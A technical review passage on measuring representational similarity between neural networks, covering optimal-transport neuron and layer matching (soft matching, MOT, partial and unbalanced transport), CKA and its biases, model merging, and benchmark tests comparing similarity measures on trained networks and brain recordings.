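The soft matching distance of Khosla and Williams uses exact transport to match the neurons of two layers. The best transport plan minimises the average squared distance between the activation lists of matched neurons. Centring each list and scaling it to length 1 makes the squared distance between two lists equal to 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two neurons and 1 − ρ is called the correlation distance. The best plan then also maximises the average correlation between matched neurons, which serves as a similarity score.

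When both layers have n neurons, some optimal plan is a one-to-one matching. The valid plans are 1/n times the *doubly stochastic* matrices, whose rows and columns each sum to 1. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, the corners of this set are the permutation matrices, which pair each row with exactly one column. Some corner is optimal, so splitting a neuron's mass brings no advantage. When the widths differ, splitting is unavoidable. If one layer has two neurons and the other three, each neuron in the first has mass 1/2, but each neuron in the second can receive only 1/3.

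The resulting distance is the same in both directions and satisfies the triangle inequality, so two layers that are both close to a third cannot be far from each other. Khosla and Williams showed that greedy matching of neurons lacks this property, using an example of two unrelated small networks and a large one that contains both. Soft matching gives each small network a score of only 0.5 with the large one, because each matches only half of the large network's neurons.

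The invented layers X, Y and Z show how this score differs from CKA. X and Y share only topic, so their topic neurons correlate at 1 and the remaining pair at 0, and the soft matching score is 0.5. X and Z share both topic and form, so both pairs of neurons correlate at 1 and the score is 1. CKA ranked the layers in the opposite order, giving 0.99 for X and Y and 0.22 for X and Z. The rankings differ because correlation ignores how strongly a neuron varies. Soft matching therefore gives full weight to weak properties that CKA nearly ignores, but it also counts a neuron carrying only faint noise as much as any other.

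Rotation changes the soft matching score but not CKA. If we rotate X by 45 degrees, each new neuron blends topic and form. In the best one-to-one matching between the rotated X and the original, one pair of neurons has a correlation of 0.95 and the other 0.32, for an average of 0.63. Even flipping a neuron's sign changes the score. A neuron that rises on chess texts and one that falls on them by the same amount have a correlation of −1 and so the highest possible transport cost, although a linear probe could recover the topic equally well from either.

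Sensitivity to rotation is useful only if trained networks favour particular axes. Khosla and Williams tested this on convolutional image classifiers by gradually rotating one network's activations, from no rotation to a random one, and computing the soft matching score at each stage. The score fell steadily as the rotation increased, for networks trained from different random starts, for two different architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16) and for networks trained on different image sets. If the axes were arbitrary, rotating them would have made no systematic difference. Khosla and Williams suggest that the axes matter because networks apply a non-linear function to each neuron separately, so rotating a layer's activations is not the harmless change it would be in a purely linear network.

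This explanation does not apply to a transformer's residual stream, the running sum that each block reads from and adds to. No neuron-by-neuron non-linearity acts on the stream, and Shah and Khosla cite earlier work showing that it lacks preferred axes. Two transformers could therefore hold the same information in differently rotated streams, and neuron matching would score them as dissimilar.

### Matching all layers at once

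Soft matching compares only two layers at a time. Shah and Khosla's Multi-Level Optimal Transport (MOT) uses it as the first of two levels. This kind of nested transport predates MOT. *Hierarchical Optimal Transport for Multimodal Distribution Alignment* used clusters within datasets to improve the overall alignment between the datasets.

Let the first network have L layers with activations X₁ to X_L, and the second M layers with activations Y₁ to Y_M. For every pair of layers ℓ and m, MOT solves the transport problem between their neurons with correlation distance as the cost. This gives a neuron plan Q_ℓm and its cost C_ℓm. MOT then uses the L × M table of these costs to solve a second transport problem between the layers, which gives a layer plan P. In this second problem, each layer of the first network has mass 1/L and each layer of the second has mass 1/M.

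MOT then tests the plans by using them to reconstruct one network's activations from the other's. The estimate for layer ℓ is

X̂_ℓ = L Σₘ P_ℓm Yₘ Q_ℓmᵀ

Each product YₘQ_ℓmᵀ is a prediction of layer ℓ from layer m alone, in which each neuron is a mixture of the neurons matched to it. The layer plan weights these predictions. Row ℓ of P adds up to 1/L, so multiplying by L makes the weights add up to 1. With the plan from the two-against-three example, the estimate for A1 is two-thirds of the prediction from B1 plus one-third of the prediction from B2.

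MOT computes the correlation between each neuron's real and reconstructed activations on inputs not used for fitting, then averages these correlations over the neurons in a layer. The global score is the average of the layer scores over the L layers. Shah and Khosla describe the alignment as symmetric, which is true of the plan and its cost but not of the score. The score measures only how well the second network reconstructs the first, and reconstructing the second from the first will generally give a different number because it averages over different neurons.

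A simpler design would put all the neurons of each network into one set and solve a single transport problem. This would take longer to run and would let neurons in early layers match freely with neurons in late layers. In Shah and Khosla's tests on brain recordings, it reconstructed activity less accurately than MOT. The version of the paper with the earlier title, *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Hierarchical Optimal Transport*, also describes a third level, which matches stages of two training runs.

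MOT does not use the order of the layers, so a diagonal band in P is a finding rather than an assumption. However, the fixed totals largely determine how many layers each layer is spread over. When L = M, an exact solution matches layers one to one, for the same reason as with neurons. For networks of 12 and 48 layers, we can multiply every total by 48, so that each layer of the shallower network has mass 4 and each layer of the deeper network has mass 1. When all totals are whole numbers, so are the entries of a corner plan, which means that a layer with mass 1 cannot be split. Unless several plans tie, each layer of the shallower network is therefore matched to exactly four layers of the deeper one, whatever the activations are. Shah and Khosla interpret the spread of a shallow model's layer over several consecutive layers of a deeper model as a sign that the deeper model divides the same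 computation into more steps. The number of matched layers is not informative here, although the fact that they are consecutive is.

### Which solver, and what it costs

Shah and Khosla do not name a solver for MOT, but it appears to be exact rather than Sinkhorn. Their two transport problems contain no entropy term, and the running time they give for one pair of layers, O(n³ log n), is the same as that of the network simplex algorithm in the soft matching work. Cui and colleagues later built on the same two-level scheme, adding entropy terms at both levels and using Sinkhorn throughout.

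For two networks of L layers with n neurons each, MOT solves L² neuron-level problems, which takes O(L²n³ log n) time in total. Doubling the depth of both networks quadruples the work, while doubling the width increases it slightly more than eightfold. The layer-level problem adds almost nothing. For two layers of 4,096 neurons, n³ log n is about 6 × 10¹¹, whereas a thousand Sinkhorn rounds take about 3 × 10¹⁰ operations, since each round passes twice through the 17 million entries of K. These figures ignore constant factors, and the number of rounds depends on ε, but the difference makes Sinkhorn attractive for wide layers. Using only a random sample of neurons also saves time. When Shah and Khosla tried this on the larger of two language models, reconstruction quality declined gradually as the sample shrank.

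### Adding rotations

Because neuron matching fails when two networks hold the same information along different axes, Shah and Khosla also propose a variant called MOT+R. For each pair of layers it fits a rotation or reflection R as well as a neuron plan, and the cost becomes the remaining error:

C_ℓm = min ‖X_ℓR − YₘQᵀ‖²

No known formula gives the best Q and R together, so the method alternates between them. It holds R fixed and solves the transport problem for Q on the rotated activations, then holds Q fixed and finds the best R with orthogonal Procrustes, which takes one singular value decomposition. It then recomputes the layer plan from the new costs. To reconstruct the original neurons, it applies the neuron plan and reverses the rotation.

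The transport step minimises correlation distance, whereas the Procrustes step minimises squared error. Improving one measure can worsen the other, so alternating between the steps is not guaranteed to find the best pair of transport plan and rotation. For 1,000 neurons, the rotation also has about 500,000 adjustable parameters, so testing on held-out inputs is essential.

MOT+R loses some of the detail that made neuron matching attractive, because row i of Q now refers to an axis that mixes many neurons instead of to neuron i. To find the counterpart of a labelled neuron, a researcher has to combine Q with R, and the result is generally a weighted mixture of neurons. Shah and Khosla found that the rotation step required too much computation for their main comparisons of language models, and used it chiefly on vision transformers.

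### Using CKA as the layer cost

The layer-level problem requires only one number for each pair of layers, which does not have to come from a neuron plan. CKA lies between 0 and 1, so 1 − CKA can serve as the cost. This combination is an illustration and not part of MOT. Because the entries of P add up to 1, minimising the total cost is the same as maximising the average CKA of the matched layers.

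Suppose the scores in the earlier invented grid, where greedy matching from A's side paired both A1 and A2 with B2, are CKA values. The costs of matching to B1, B2 and B3 are then (0.4, 0.3, 0.5) for A1 and (0.6, 0.1, 0.2) for A2. Only B1 has a lower cost from A1 than from A2, so A1 supplies all of B1. A1's remaining 1/6 goes to B2, where using A1 instead of A2 adds 0.2 to the cost per unit, compared with 0.3 at B3. The plan is the same as in the first example, and the average CKA over the matched layers is 0.73.

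This version is invariant to rotation without the alternating procedure, and it doesn't require solving the neuron-level transport problems. But it yields no neuron plans, so it can't be used to reconstruct held-out activations. It also has CKA's faults. A layer plan based on 1 − CKA will mostly match layers by their largest principal directions, and within a block of layers where CKA is uniformly high, tiny differences will determine which layers the plan pairs.

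### When a layer has no counterpart

The fixed totals prevent a few layers from taking all the matches, but they also force every layer to match something. Suppose B2 were unlike anything in network A, and its costs rose by 0.6, from 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.9 and 1.0. The plan would not change, because B2 must receive 1/3 of the mass in any valid plan, so adding 0.6 to each of its costs raises the total cost of every valid plan by 0.2. A1 would still send 1/3 of its mass to B2, and the only sign of the poor match would be the total cost, which would rise from 0.217 to 0.417.

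A cell of the plan is therefore a share of mass, not a degree of similarity. Even two unrelated networks receive a full plan whose rows add up correctly, so P_ℓm alone does not show how much of layer ℓ's representation layer m explains, although Shah and Khosla describe it as that fraction. To interpret a match, a researcher also has to look at its cost or at the held-out reconstruction.

The same objection applies to neurons. In *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026) argue that some neurons are noisy or inactive and others exist in only one model, so a method that must match every neuron will produce false pairs. They let each row and column of the transport plan add up to less than its full mass, while the whole plan adds up to a chosen fraction s. One way to solve this problem is to add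 dummy items to both sides and use an ordinary transport solver. Any mass that goes to a dummy counts as unmatched.

In one simulation, Kapoor and colleagues created two populations of 120 and 190 neurons, in which 100 neurons had true partners and the rest were random noise. Ordinary soft matching paired noise with noise, whereas the partial version left the noise unmatched. In a second simulation, they compared a reference population of 100 neurons with two candidates. The first contained all 100 neurons plus 60 of noise, and the second had 100 neurons, of which 80 matched the reference. Ordinary soft matching scored the second higher (0.415 against 0.339), while partial matching scored the first higher (0.715 against 0.645). Kapoor and colleagues consider the partial ranking correct because the first candidate preserves more of the reference. But a larger share of the second candidate's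 neurons match (80 percent against 63), so a researcher who also cares about what a network contains besides the shared part might reasonably prefer the ordinary score.

Some evidence from trained networks also suggests that the division into matched and unmatched neurons is meaningful. Kapoor and colleagues generated, for each neuron, the image that excites it most. These images were similar for well-matched neurons in different models and different for unmatched neurons. The matching did not use the images, so they are a fairly independent check.

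The weakness of partial matching is that its result depends on the choice of s. Reducing s removes the highest-cost matches first, so almost any two networks look alike if s is small enough. Kapoor and colleagues compute the cost for a range of values and choose the point where the curve of cost against s bends most sharply. In the simulation with 120 and 190 neurons, this gave s = 0.47, slightly below the 0.53 needed to include every true partner. The partial distance also no longer satisfies the triangle inequality.

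Kapoor and colleagues apply the method to neurons, but the same relaxation works for layers. In the two-against-three example, s = 2/3 matches A1 to B1 and A2 to B3 and leaves out B2, just as greedy matching from A's side does. Raising s to 1 includes B2, which holds a third of the mass but accounts for more than half of the total cost. As s grows, the cost per unit of added mass rises from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.3 and then 0.4, so the bends in the curve are all equally sharp and don't help in choosing s.

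*Unbalanced* transport is a softer alternative that replaces the fixed totals with a penalty of strength ρ for departing from them. If the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, the only change to Sinkhorn is to raise each rescaling factor to the power ρ/(ρ + ε). When ρ is large, this power is close to 1 and the totals are almost fixed, but when ρ is small, it is close to 0 and layers with high costs lose most of their mass. The researcher has to choose ρ instead of s.

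### Merging models with transport plans

A neuron plan can also be used to change a network's weights. The simplest way to merge two networks of the same shape is to average their weights, but neurons are numbered arbitrarily, so the average mixes unrelated weights. OTFusion, which Singh and Jaggi introduced in 2020, aligns one network with the other before averaging. If Tₗ₋₁ and Tₗ are the transport plans for the previous and current layers, it replaces the weights W between those layers with Tₗ₋₁ᵀWTₗ, up to scaling.

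*Transformer Fusion with Optimal Transport* (Imfeld, Graldi and colleagues, 2023) extended this to transformers, including pairs of different widths. The residual stream complicates the matching because a layer's output and the stream it joins each have their own transport plan, but the next layer needs a single plan. The method averages the two or weights them by the size of the activations. Attention is also a complication, because it multiplies two sets of activations, called queries and keys, to determine which tokens influence each other. If T is a permutation, reordering both sets by T leaves the product unchanged because TTᵀ is the identity, but a soft plan does not have this property.

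Singh and Jaggi had found that one-to-one alignment gave better merged models than soft alignment in simpler networks, but Imfeld and colleagues found the opposite in transformers. They used Sinkhorn, so the regularisation strength affected the merged model as well as the speed of the calculation. After brief further training, the merged models outperformed both parent models by about one percentage point.

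Cui and colleagues merge language models that differ in depth as well as width, using the entropic version of the two-level scheme. For a weight matrix W_B in the source model, they compute one neuron plan for its inputs and another for its outputs. The transported matrix Q_out W_B Q_inᵀ maps the target model's activations to the source model's neurons, applies the source model's weights, and maps the result back to the target model's neurons. A layer plan then combines the transported matrices from all source layers. The method changes only the weights of the target model's most active neurons, freezes the transferred part and trains the rest.

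The merged models outperformed the original small models on tasks in languages with little training data, such as Cantonese and Malaysian. This suggests that the plans carry useful information from one model to the other. It is weaker evidence that the matched neurons compute the same thing, because training after the merge can repair poor matches. Repeating the merge with a shuffled plan and the same amount of training would show how much the matching contributes.

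## Tests on pairs whose true match is known

CKA and optimal transport return an answer for any two networks, but for most pairs nobody knows the right answer. Researchers therefore also test these methods on pairs for which they know the right answer in advance, usually because they built the networks to be alike in a known way.

### Finding the same layer in a twin network

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a 10-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, each from a different random start. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy and counted a success if the two layers were in the same position. They left out the output layer, so guessing would succeed about one time in nine.

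| Measure | Correct layer found (%) |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3 |
| Gaussian CKA, σ at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 of the median distance | 80.6, 99.1, 99.3 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 |
| Linear HSIC (CKA without the normalisation) | 22.2 |
| Canonical correlation, five variants | 1.4 to 15.1 |

Normalisation matters a great deal in CKA because, without it, a layer with large activations can look similar to every other layer. The variants of canonical correlation did about as well as guessing, except for the one that scored 1.4 percent, which must have consistently ranked some wrong layer above the true match. Two of the methods behind these variants were designed to cope with noise. SVCCA drops the smallest principal directions before computing the correlations, and projection-weighted canonical correlation (PWCCA) gives more weight to correlations that account for more of the layer.

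The accuracy of 99.3 percent means that CKA was almost always higher between layers in the same position than between other pairs. It doesn't show that the matched layers are similar in absolute terms, because the test uses only the order of the scores. A layer's position also affects its representations in ways that have little to do with what the network has learned. For example, later layers of a convolutional network combine information from larger parts of the image, and a measure might find the right layer from that alone. Running the same test on untrained networks would help to separate the effects of position from those of learning. Kornblith and colleagues plotted CKA between untrained networks but didn't report the test's accuracy on them.

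CKA was no longer ahead of the other measures when they repeated the test on transformers. They trained ten encoders to translate English into German, each with 12 sublayers alternating between attention and feed-forward steps, and compared them on 75,804 tokens. Guessing would identify the correct sublayer 8 percent of the time. The table shows the percentage of sublayers that four of the measures identified correctly, with activations recorded at each of four points.

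| Measure | After layer normalisation | After scaling | After the attention or feed-forward step | After adding to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| Gaussian CKA, σ at 0.4 | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |
| Mean squared canonical correlation | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| Linear regression | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |

Canonical correlation beat linear CKA at three of the four recording points. One likely reason is that there were far more tokens than neurons, so the theorem about wide layers did not apply. The scaling step multiplies each neuron by its own learned factor. Canonical correlation is invariant to this and scored 87.8 before and after, while linear CKA rose by 17 points, which supports the argument that the relative sizes of directions carry information. But even among identical architectures, the best measure depends on where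 in the layer one records activations.

### Whether a measure tracks changes in function

The layer test assumes that networks trained from different random starts are essentially alike. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) wanted a standard that did not rely on this assumption. They argued that a measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a representation can be used for, and insensitive to other changes.

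They first tried this on BERT, a language model whose base version has 12 layers of 768 neurons. They deleted the principal directions of the last layer, starting with the smallest, and tracked how well a linear probe could tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the distance between two BERT models trained from different random starts. CKA was insensitive, as the eigenvalue formula predicts. It reached this threshold only after they had deleted 97 percent of the directions, leaving about 23. By then the probe's accuracy had fallen from 80 to 63 percent, where guessing would give 50. Orthogonal Procrustes detected the change when about 85 percent of the directions had been deleted and accuracy was 70 percent. PWCCA detected it at about 55 percent deleted, when accuracy was 75 percent.

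PWCCA had the opposite weakness. It placed layer 7 of one BERT model further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer in its own model. CKA could distinguish the second model's layer 7 from layers 4 and 10 of the first, and Procrustes could distinguish layers that were at least four or five apart.

Ding and colleagues then turned these observations into a general test. From a set of representations, they took the one with the highest accuracy on some task as the reference. For each of the others, they recorded the difference in accuracy from the reference and its distance from the reference under the measure. The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between these two quantities for the language models. The correlation is 1 if both quantities rank the representations in the same order, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

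| What varies | Task | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start and layer depth | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.876 | 0.862 | 0.763 |
| Random start and layer depth | Probe: film reviews | 0.905 | 0.890 | 0.829 |
| Random start and deleted directions | Probe: film reviews | 0.751 | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| Random start of fine-tuning | Inference with misleading word overlap | 0.462 | 0.551 | 0.568 |
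| Random starts of pretraining and fine-tuning | Inference with antonyms | 0.227 | 0.243 | 0.204 |
| Random starts of pretraining and fine-tuning | Inference with numbers | 0.122 | 0.071 | 0.031 |

CKA scores highest where depth varies, but this comparison partly repeats the layer test. Probe accuracy changes strongly with depth, so any measure that grows with the distance between layers will do well. Procrustes never scores far below the best measure and has the highest average score for language.

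The fourth row compares 100 BERT models that differ only in the random seed used for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. They all did about equally well on ordinary sentences, but on sentences where shared words suggest the wrong answer, their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60 percent. Ding and colleagues computed the similarities from ordinary sentences only, but they were still somewhat predictive of failures on the misleading ones. CKA was the least predictive, and at most layers its gap to the other two measures was statistically significant.

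No measure did well in the last two rows. The same was true for image classifiers tested on corrupted photographs, where CKA and Procrustes had correlations of 0.04 and 0.06. Ding and colleagues suggest that the accuracies may have varied too little, or that differences from pretraining and fine-tuning are hard to account for together. A perfect correlation was not expected, because a distance reflects every difference between two representations and a task reflects only one. But with a correlation near zero, a researcher could not have used the score to predict the failure.

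### Six tests and 24 measures

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a much broader comparison, covering 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of text, images and graphs (such as papers linked by citations). Two of its six tests resemble those of Ding and colleagues. One checks whether similarity falls as two models' accuracies diverge, and the other does the same for their outputs on individual inputs. A third checks whether layers of one network become less similar the further apart they are.

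In the remaining three tests, the researchers trained groups of five models and required a similarity measure to rate models in the same group as more similar than models in different groups. In the first, the groups differed in how random their training labels were, and in the second, in how distorted their training data was. The third added a *shortcut*, an artificial clue to the right label, such as a coloured dot in an image or a special token at the start of a sentence, and varied how often the clue was correct. Before using the groups, Klabunde and colleagues checked that the models behaved differently, and dropped groups whose accuracies overlapped.

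Across all models and tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. Its results on individual tests were much more mixed. The next table gives its score and its rank among the 24 measures for one model and dataset in each domain. The ranks are based on the published scores, and tied measures share the best rank.

| Test | BERT, film reviews | ResNet18, photographs | GraphSAGE, linked images |
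|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.06 (10th) | 0.36 (1st) | 0.27 (10th) |
| Difference in outputs | 0.48 (7th) | 0.30 (3rd) | 0.58 (4th) |
| Random labels | 0.59 (7th) | 1.00 (1st) | 0.66 (6th) |
| Shortcuts | 0.38 (13th) | 1.00 (1st) | 1.00 (1st) |
| Distorted training data | 0.61 (2nd) | 0.90 (5th) | 0.75 (11th) |
| Order of layers | 0.96 (8th) | 0.87 (5th) | 0.89 (14th) |

CKA won none of the six tests on this BERT model, so its first place for language reflects consistency over many models. The scores for the first two tests and the last are rank correlations. The scores for the three group tests are areas under a precision-recall curve, which equal 1 when every pair within a group is more similar than every pair from different groups.

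The shortcut test is the most relevant for a researcher interested in shared concepts, because it checks whether a measure can distinguish models that use a feature from models that do not. CKA separated the image models perfectly. On BERT it scored 0.38, where guessing would give about 0.29 for three groups of five models. The best measures, which compare only the nearest neighbours of each input, reached 0.64. Two language models can therefore differ in whether they rely on a planted clue with little effect on their CKA.

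*ReSi* also tests whether a layer's overall magnitude can be ignored. Two of its measures fit the best rotation between layers, but only one first scales the representations to the same size. On BERT models trained with random labels, the measure that scales them scored 0.49 and the other scored 0.86. In this test, much of the evidence that a model had memorised its training data was in the magnitude, which CKA also discards.

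The 24 measures don't include soft matching or MOT. The most similar one pairs neurons one to one by correlation, as optimal transport does when two layers have equal width. CKA scored higher than this measure on all six tests for ResNet18 and on five of the six for BERT. In the test based on the order of ResNet18's layers, one-to-one matching scored 0.01 and CKA scored 0.87. This is indirect evidence about optimal transport, but it suggests that matching single neurons can miss relations between layers that CKA detects.

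Klabunde and colleagues used the last hidden layer for every test except the one on layer order. They could confirm from a model's predictions that its last layer reflected a shortcut, but not that an earlier layer did. The results are therefore a weaker guide to the middle layers, where researchers often look for concepts.

### Matching the visual areas of two people

Shah and Khosla tested MOT on human brains using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity in small blocks called voxels. Four people had each viewed the same 1,000 photographs. Shah and Khosla treated seven visual regions (V1 to V4, plus a lateral, a dorsal and a ventral region) as layers and the voxels as neurons. The correct matches are known from anatomy, since each region in one person should match the same region in another, such as V1 with V1.

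The table gives the average correlation between real and reconstructed activity on held-out photographs for three of the six pairs of people. Results for the other three pairs are similar.

| Pair | MOT | Greedy matching | MOT with regions shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.244 | 0.245 | 0.135 |
| A and C | 0.199 | 0.202 | 0.110 |
| B and C | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.126 |

MOT reconstructed activity no better than greedy matching. The small differences between them are within the variation between random splits of the photographs. The shuffled version keeps the best voxel plan for each pair of regions but assigns the regions at random. It scored much lower, so the choice of region matters and the task has a correct match that can be recovered.

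MOT found that answer for all six pairs of people. Shah and Khosla report that greedy matching produced no such structure for any pair, but it came close by their own scores. They score each plan as 1 minus the average difference in position between matched regions, on a scale where the first and last positions are 1 apart. MOT scored 1.00 every time, and greedy matching scored 0.98 for four pairs and 0.93 for two. If one of the seven regions is matched to the neighbour of its true partner, the score falls by 1/7 × 1/6, or 0.024. A score of 0.98 therefore means that greedy matching placed six regions correctly and missed the seventh by one position, while 0.93 means that its errors add up to three positions.

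### What the equal totals contribute

With seven regions on each side, the equal totals force the exact plan to match regions one to one, but they don't guarantee that the matches are correct. There are 5,040 possible one-to-one matchings, so MOT did not find the correct one for every pair of people by chance.

The one-to-one constraint makes the task easier because it can correct a match that is only narrowly wrong. Suppose that the cost of matching V1 in the first brain is 0.50 with V1 in the second and 0.70 with V2, while the cost of matching V2 is 0.58 with V1 and 0.60 with V2. Greedy matching pairs both regions with V1, perhaps because the recordings there are cleaner. One-to-one matching chooses the correct pairing because its total cost is 1.10, compared with 1.28 for the swap. Greedy matching has to get seven separate decisions right, whereas MOT only needs the correct plan to have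 the lowest total cost.

The constraint builds in the experimenter's knowledge that each region has exactly one partner, which is reasonable for two human brains. The comparison therefore also shows the benefit of matching all regions jointly, which is separate from the benefit of matching neurons by optimal transport. Shah and Khosla found that greedy matching with linear regression or representational similarity analysis also failed to recover the regions, but they did not impose one-to-one matching on those scores. A one-to-one matching based on CKA might do just as well. A harder test would be to remove V3 from one brain and check how the method handles V3 in the other.

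Their test on training runs has the same issue. The developers of Pythia-14M, a small language model, released versions trained from different random starts, each with 154 checkpoints saved from before the first training step to the end. Shah and Khosla ran MOT on every pair of checkpoints across two runs, then solved a third transport problem to match the checkpoints. The resulting plan was roughly diagonal, so checkpoints from similar stages of training matched. Greedy matching showed no clear pattern.

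Here too, the two sides have the same number of checkpoints, and a single quantity that grows during training can be enough to produce a diagonal. Suppose the cost of matching two checkpoints is the squared difference in that quantity, which takes the values 1, 2 and 3 in the first run and 4, 5 and 6 in the second. Greedy matching from the first run sends all three checkpoints to the one with value 4. The one-to-one plan with the lowest cost matches 1 with 4, 2 with 5 and 3 with 6, for a total of 27, compared with 35 in reverse order. This plan is a perfect diagonal, although no two checkpoints have the same value. The Pythia result therefore shows that the two runs change in a similar direction as training proceeds, but it is weak evidence that they acquire the same concepts at the same time. The same caution applies to a diagonal between the layers of two networks.

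### From twins to unlike networks

The layer test and all the comparisons by Ding and colleagues and in *ReSi* are between models of the same architecture. Success on them may not carry over to comparisons across architectures, which also differ in width, in where activations can be recorded and in what each layer computes. Any of these differences could affect a score more than the content of the representations does. There is already some sign of this in the transformer results, where linear CKA's accuracy ranged from 73.6 to 95.6 percent depending only on where activations were recorded.

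Kornblith and colleagues compared a plain 10-layer network with a 14-layer residual network. Only CKA showed a clear band of similarity from early to late layers, even though they used the large training set so that canonical correlation would have enough images. But they judged this by eye. They couldn't measure accuracy because nobody knows which layer of the residual network truly matches, say, the plain network's fifth layer. A band that runs in the expected direction is encouraging, but many different layer pairings would produce one.

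MOT's results are considerably weaker when the two systems differ in kind. Shah and Khosla matched areas V1 to V4 of the same four people to the layers of four vision transformers. Some plans matched early areas to early layers and late areas to late layers, while others had no consistent order. Between two brains, using the correct regions instead of shuffled ones had raised the reconstruction score by 0.080 to 0.109. Between a brain and a transformer, MOT's plan scored at most 0.010 higher than a shuffled one, and for the largest DINOv2 model the shuffled plan did better for all four people. Adding rotations raised the average scores from 0.072–0.127 to 0.145–0.163, so part of the difficulty is in matching single voxels to single neurons.

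## What can raise or lower a score without a change in content

The similarity score between two networks with different architectures can rise because one network is wider, or fall because its neurons have different scales, without any change in what either network represents.

### Few inputs and many neurons

Suppose a researcher compares two layers of p neurons on n inputs, and every entry in their activation matrices, X and Y, is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The layers have nothing in common, so their true similarity is zero, but their linear CKA, ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), is positive.

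Each entry of YᵀX is a sum of n products of unrelated numbers. The products partly cancel, but the expected square of the sum is n. There are p² entries, so the numerator is about np². In XᵀX, each of the p diagonal entries is the sum of one neuron's squared activations, which is about n, and its square is about n². The other entries, roughly p² of them, again have an expected square of n. Their total is pn² + p²n = np(n + p), and the same holds for YᵀY. Dividing gives

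CKA ≈ np² / (np(n + p)) = p / (n + p)

Two unrelated layers of 4,096 neurons score about 0.80 on 1,000 inputs, 0.17 on 20,000 and 0.04 on 100,000. In general, if the layers have p and q neurons and are compared on n inputs, the score is about the geometric mean of p/(n + p) and q/(n + q).

In a wide random layer, the representations of any two inputs are nearly orthogonal, so each input is far more similar to itself than to any other. The Gram matrices of two such layers both have large diagonal entries and small entries elsewhere, and this shared pattern raises their CKA score.

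Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe demonstrate the effect in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. They compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 neurons with random matrices of 10 to 250,000 neurons. The formula predicts that the score rises from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range. They also compared two image classifiers with brain scans of people viewing 720 images. Plain CKA was high even when they replaced the scans with random numbers. With the real scans, it was only slightly higher than when they shuffled the images. The brain regions averaged from 112 to 997 voxels, so the larger ones would look more similar to any network layer because of their size alone.

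Using too few inputs also makes real differences in similarity look smaller. Gröger and colleagues analyse two layers in which each neuron correlates at ρ with its counterpart, so the true CKA is ρ². They prove that for a fixed number of inputs, the measured score tends to 1 as the layers get wider, whatever ρ is. At finite width, the same counting argument gives a score of (nρ² + p)/(n + p) for n inputs and p neurons per layer. With 4,096 neurons and 1,000 inputs, a true similarity of 0.25 produces a score of 0.85, only slightly above the 0.80 for layers with no similarity.

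Trained layers are usually less extreme because a few directions account for much of their variance. The formula still works if we replace p with the layer's *effective dimension*, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance along principal direction i. This equals p when all directions have the same variance and approaches 1 when one direction has nearly all of it. On 1,000 inputs, a layer of 4,096 neurons with an effective dimension of 50 has a chance score of about 0.05, so p/(n + p), with p as the number of neurons, is close to the worst case.

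*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact formula, valid for any data, for the average CKA when the inputs are paired at random. The average is the geometric mean of the two layers' effective dimensions, measured on those inputs, divided by n − 1, where n is the number of inputs. For the invented layers X and Z with their four texts, this average is 0.41, so their score of 0.22 was below chance.

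### Removing the inflation

*Debiased CKA* sets the diagonals of both Gram matrices to zero, which removes each input's similarity to itself. It then has to adjust the centring, because every row now lacks an entry. If K and L are the two matrices with zero diagonals and **1** is a column of ones, it replaces HSIC with

HSICᵤ = [tr(KL) + (**1**ᵀK**1**)(**1**ᵀL**1**)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(**1**ᵀKL**1**)/(n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

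in both the numerator and the denominator of CKA. Scores can now be negative. Over random pairings of the inputs they average exactly zero, with a standard deviation of about √2/n, or 0.0014 for 1,000 inputs.

When Murphy and colleagues used this version, random and shuffled scans scored zero and real scans scored slightly above zero. Early visual areas were most similar to early network layers, and later areas to later layers. Earlier studies had reported this pattern, but plain CKA had not shown it.

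Debiased CKA still has some bias. The HSICᵤ estimates it uses are unbiased, but CKA divides one of them by the square root of the product of two others, and the expected value of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the expected values. The centred kernel distance of Xiong and colleagues avoids this division, and their unbiased estimator of its square omits every term that pairs an input or a neuron with itself. They prove that squared Procrustes distance, like CKA, has no unbiased estimator.

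Xiong and colleagues treat the neurons as a random sample too, as in brain recordings. They show that the variance of the estimate is at most a constant times CKD²·ε + ε², where CKD is the true distance and ε = 1/n + 1/p + 1/q for n inputs and p and q neurons from the two networks. The complexity of the inputs does not affect this rate, so natural photographs are no harder to use than simple patterns. With 100 neurons from each network, raising the number of inputs from 100 to 1,000 lowers ε from 0.03 to 0.021, and adding more inputs cannot bring it below 0.02. They therefore recommend sampling about as many inputs as neurons.

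This advice is less relevant to artificial networks. A researcher who has recorded every neuron in a layer, and wants to know only about that layer, has not sampled neurons, so adding inputs continues to reduce the error. The distance also depends on the overall scale of the activations, which is awkward when two models' activations differ greatly in size.

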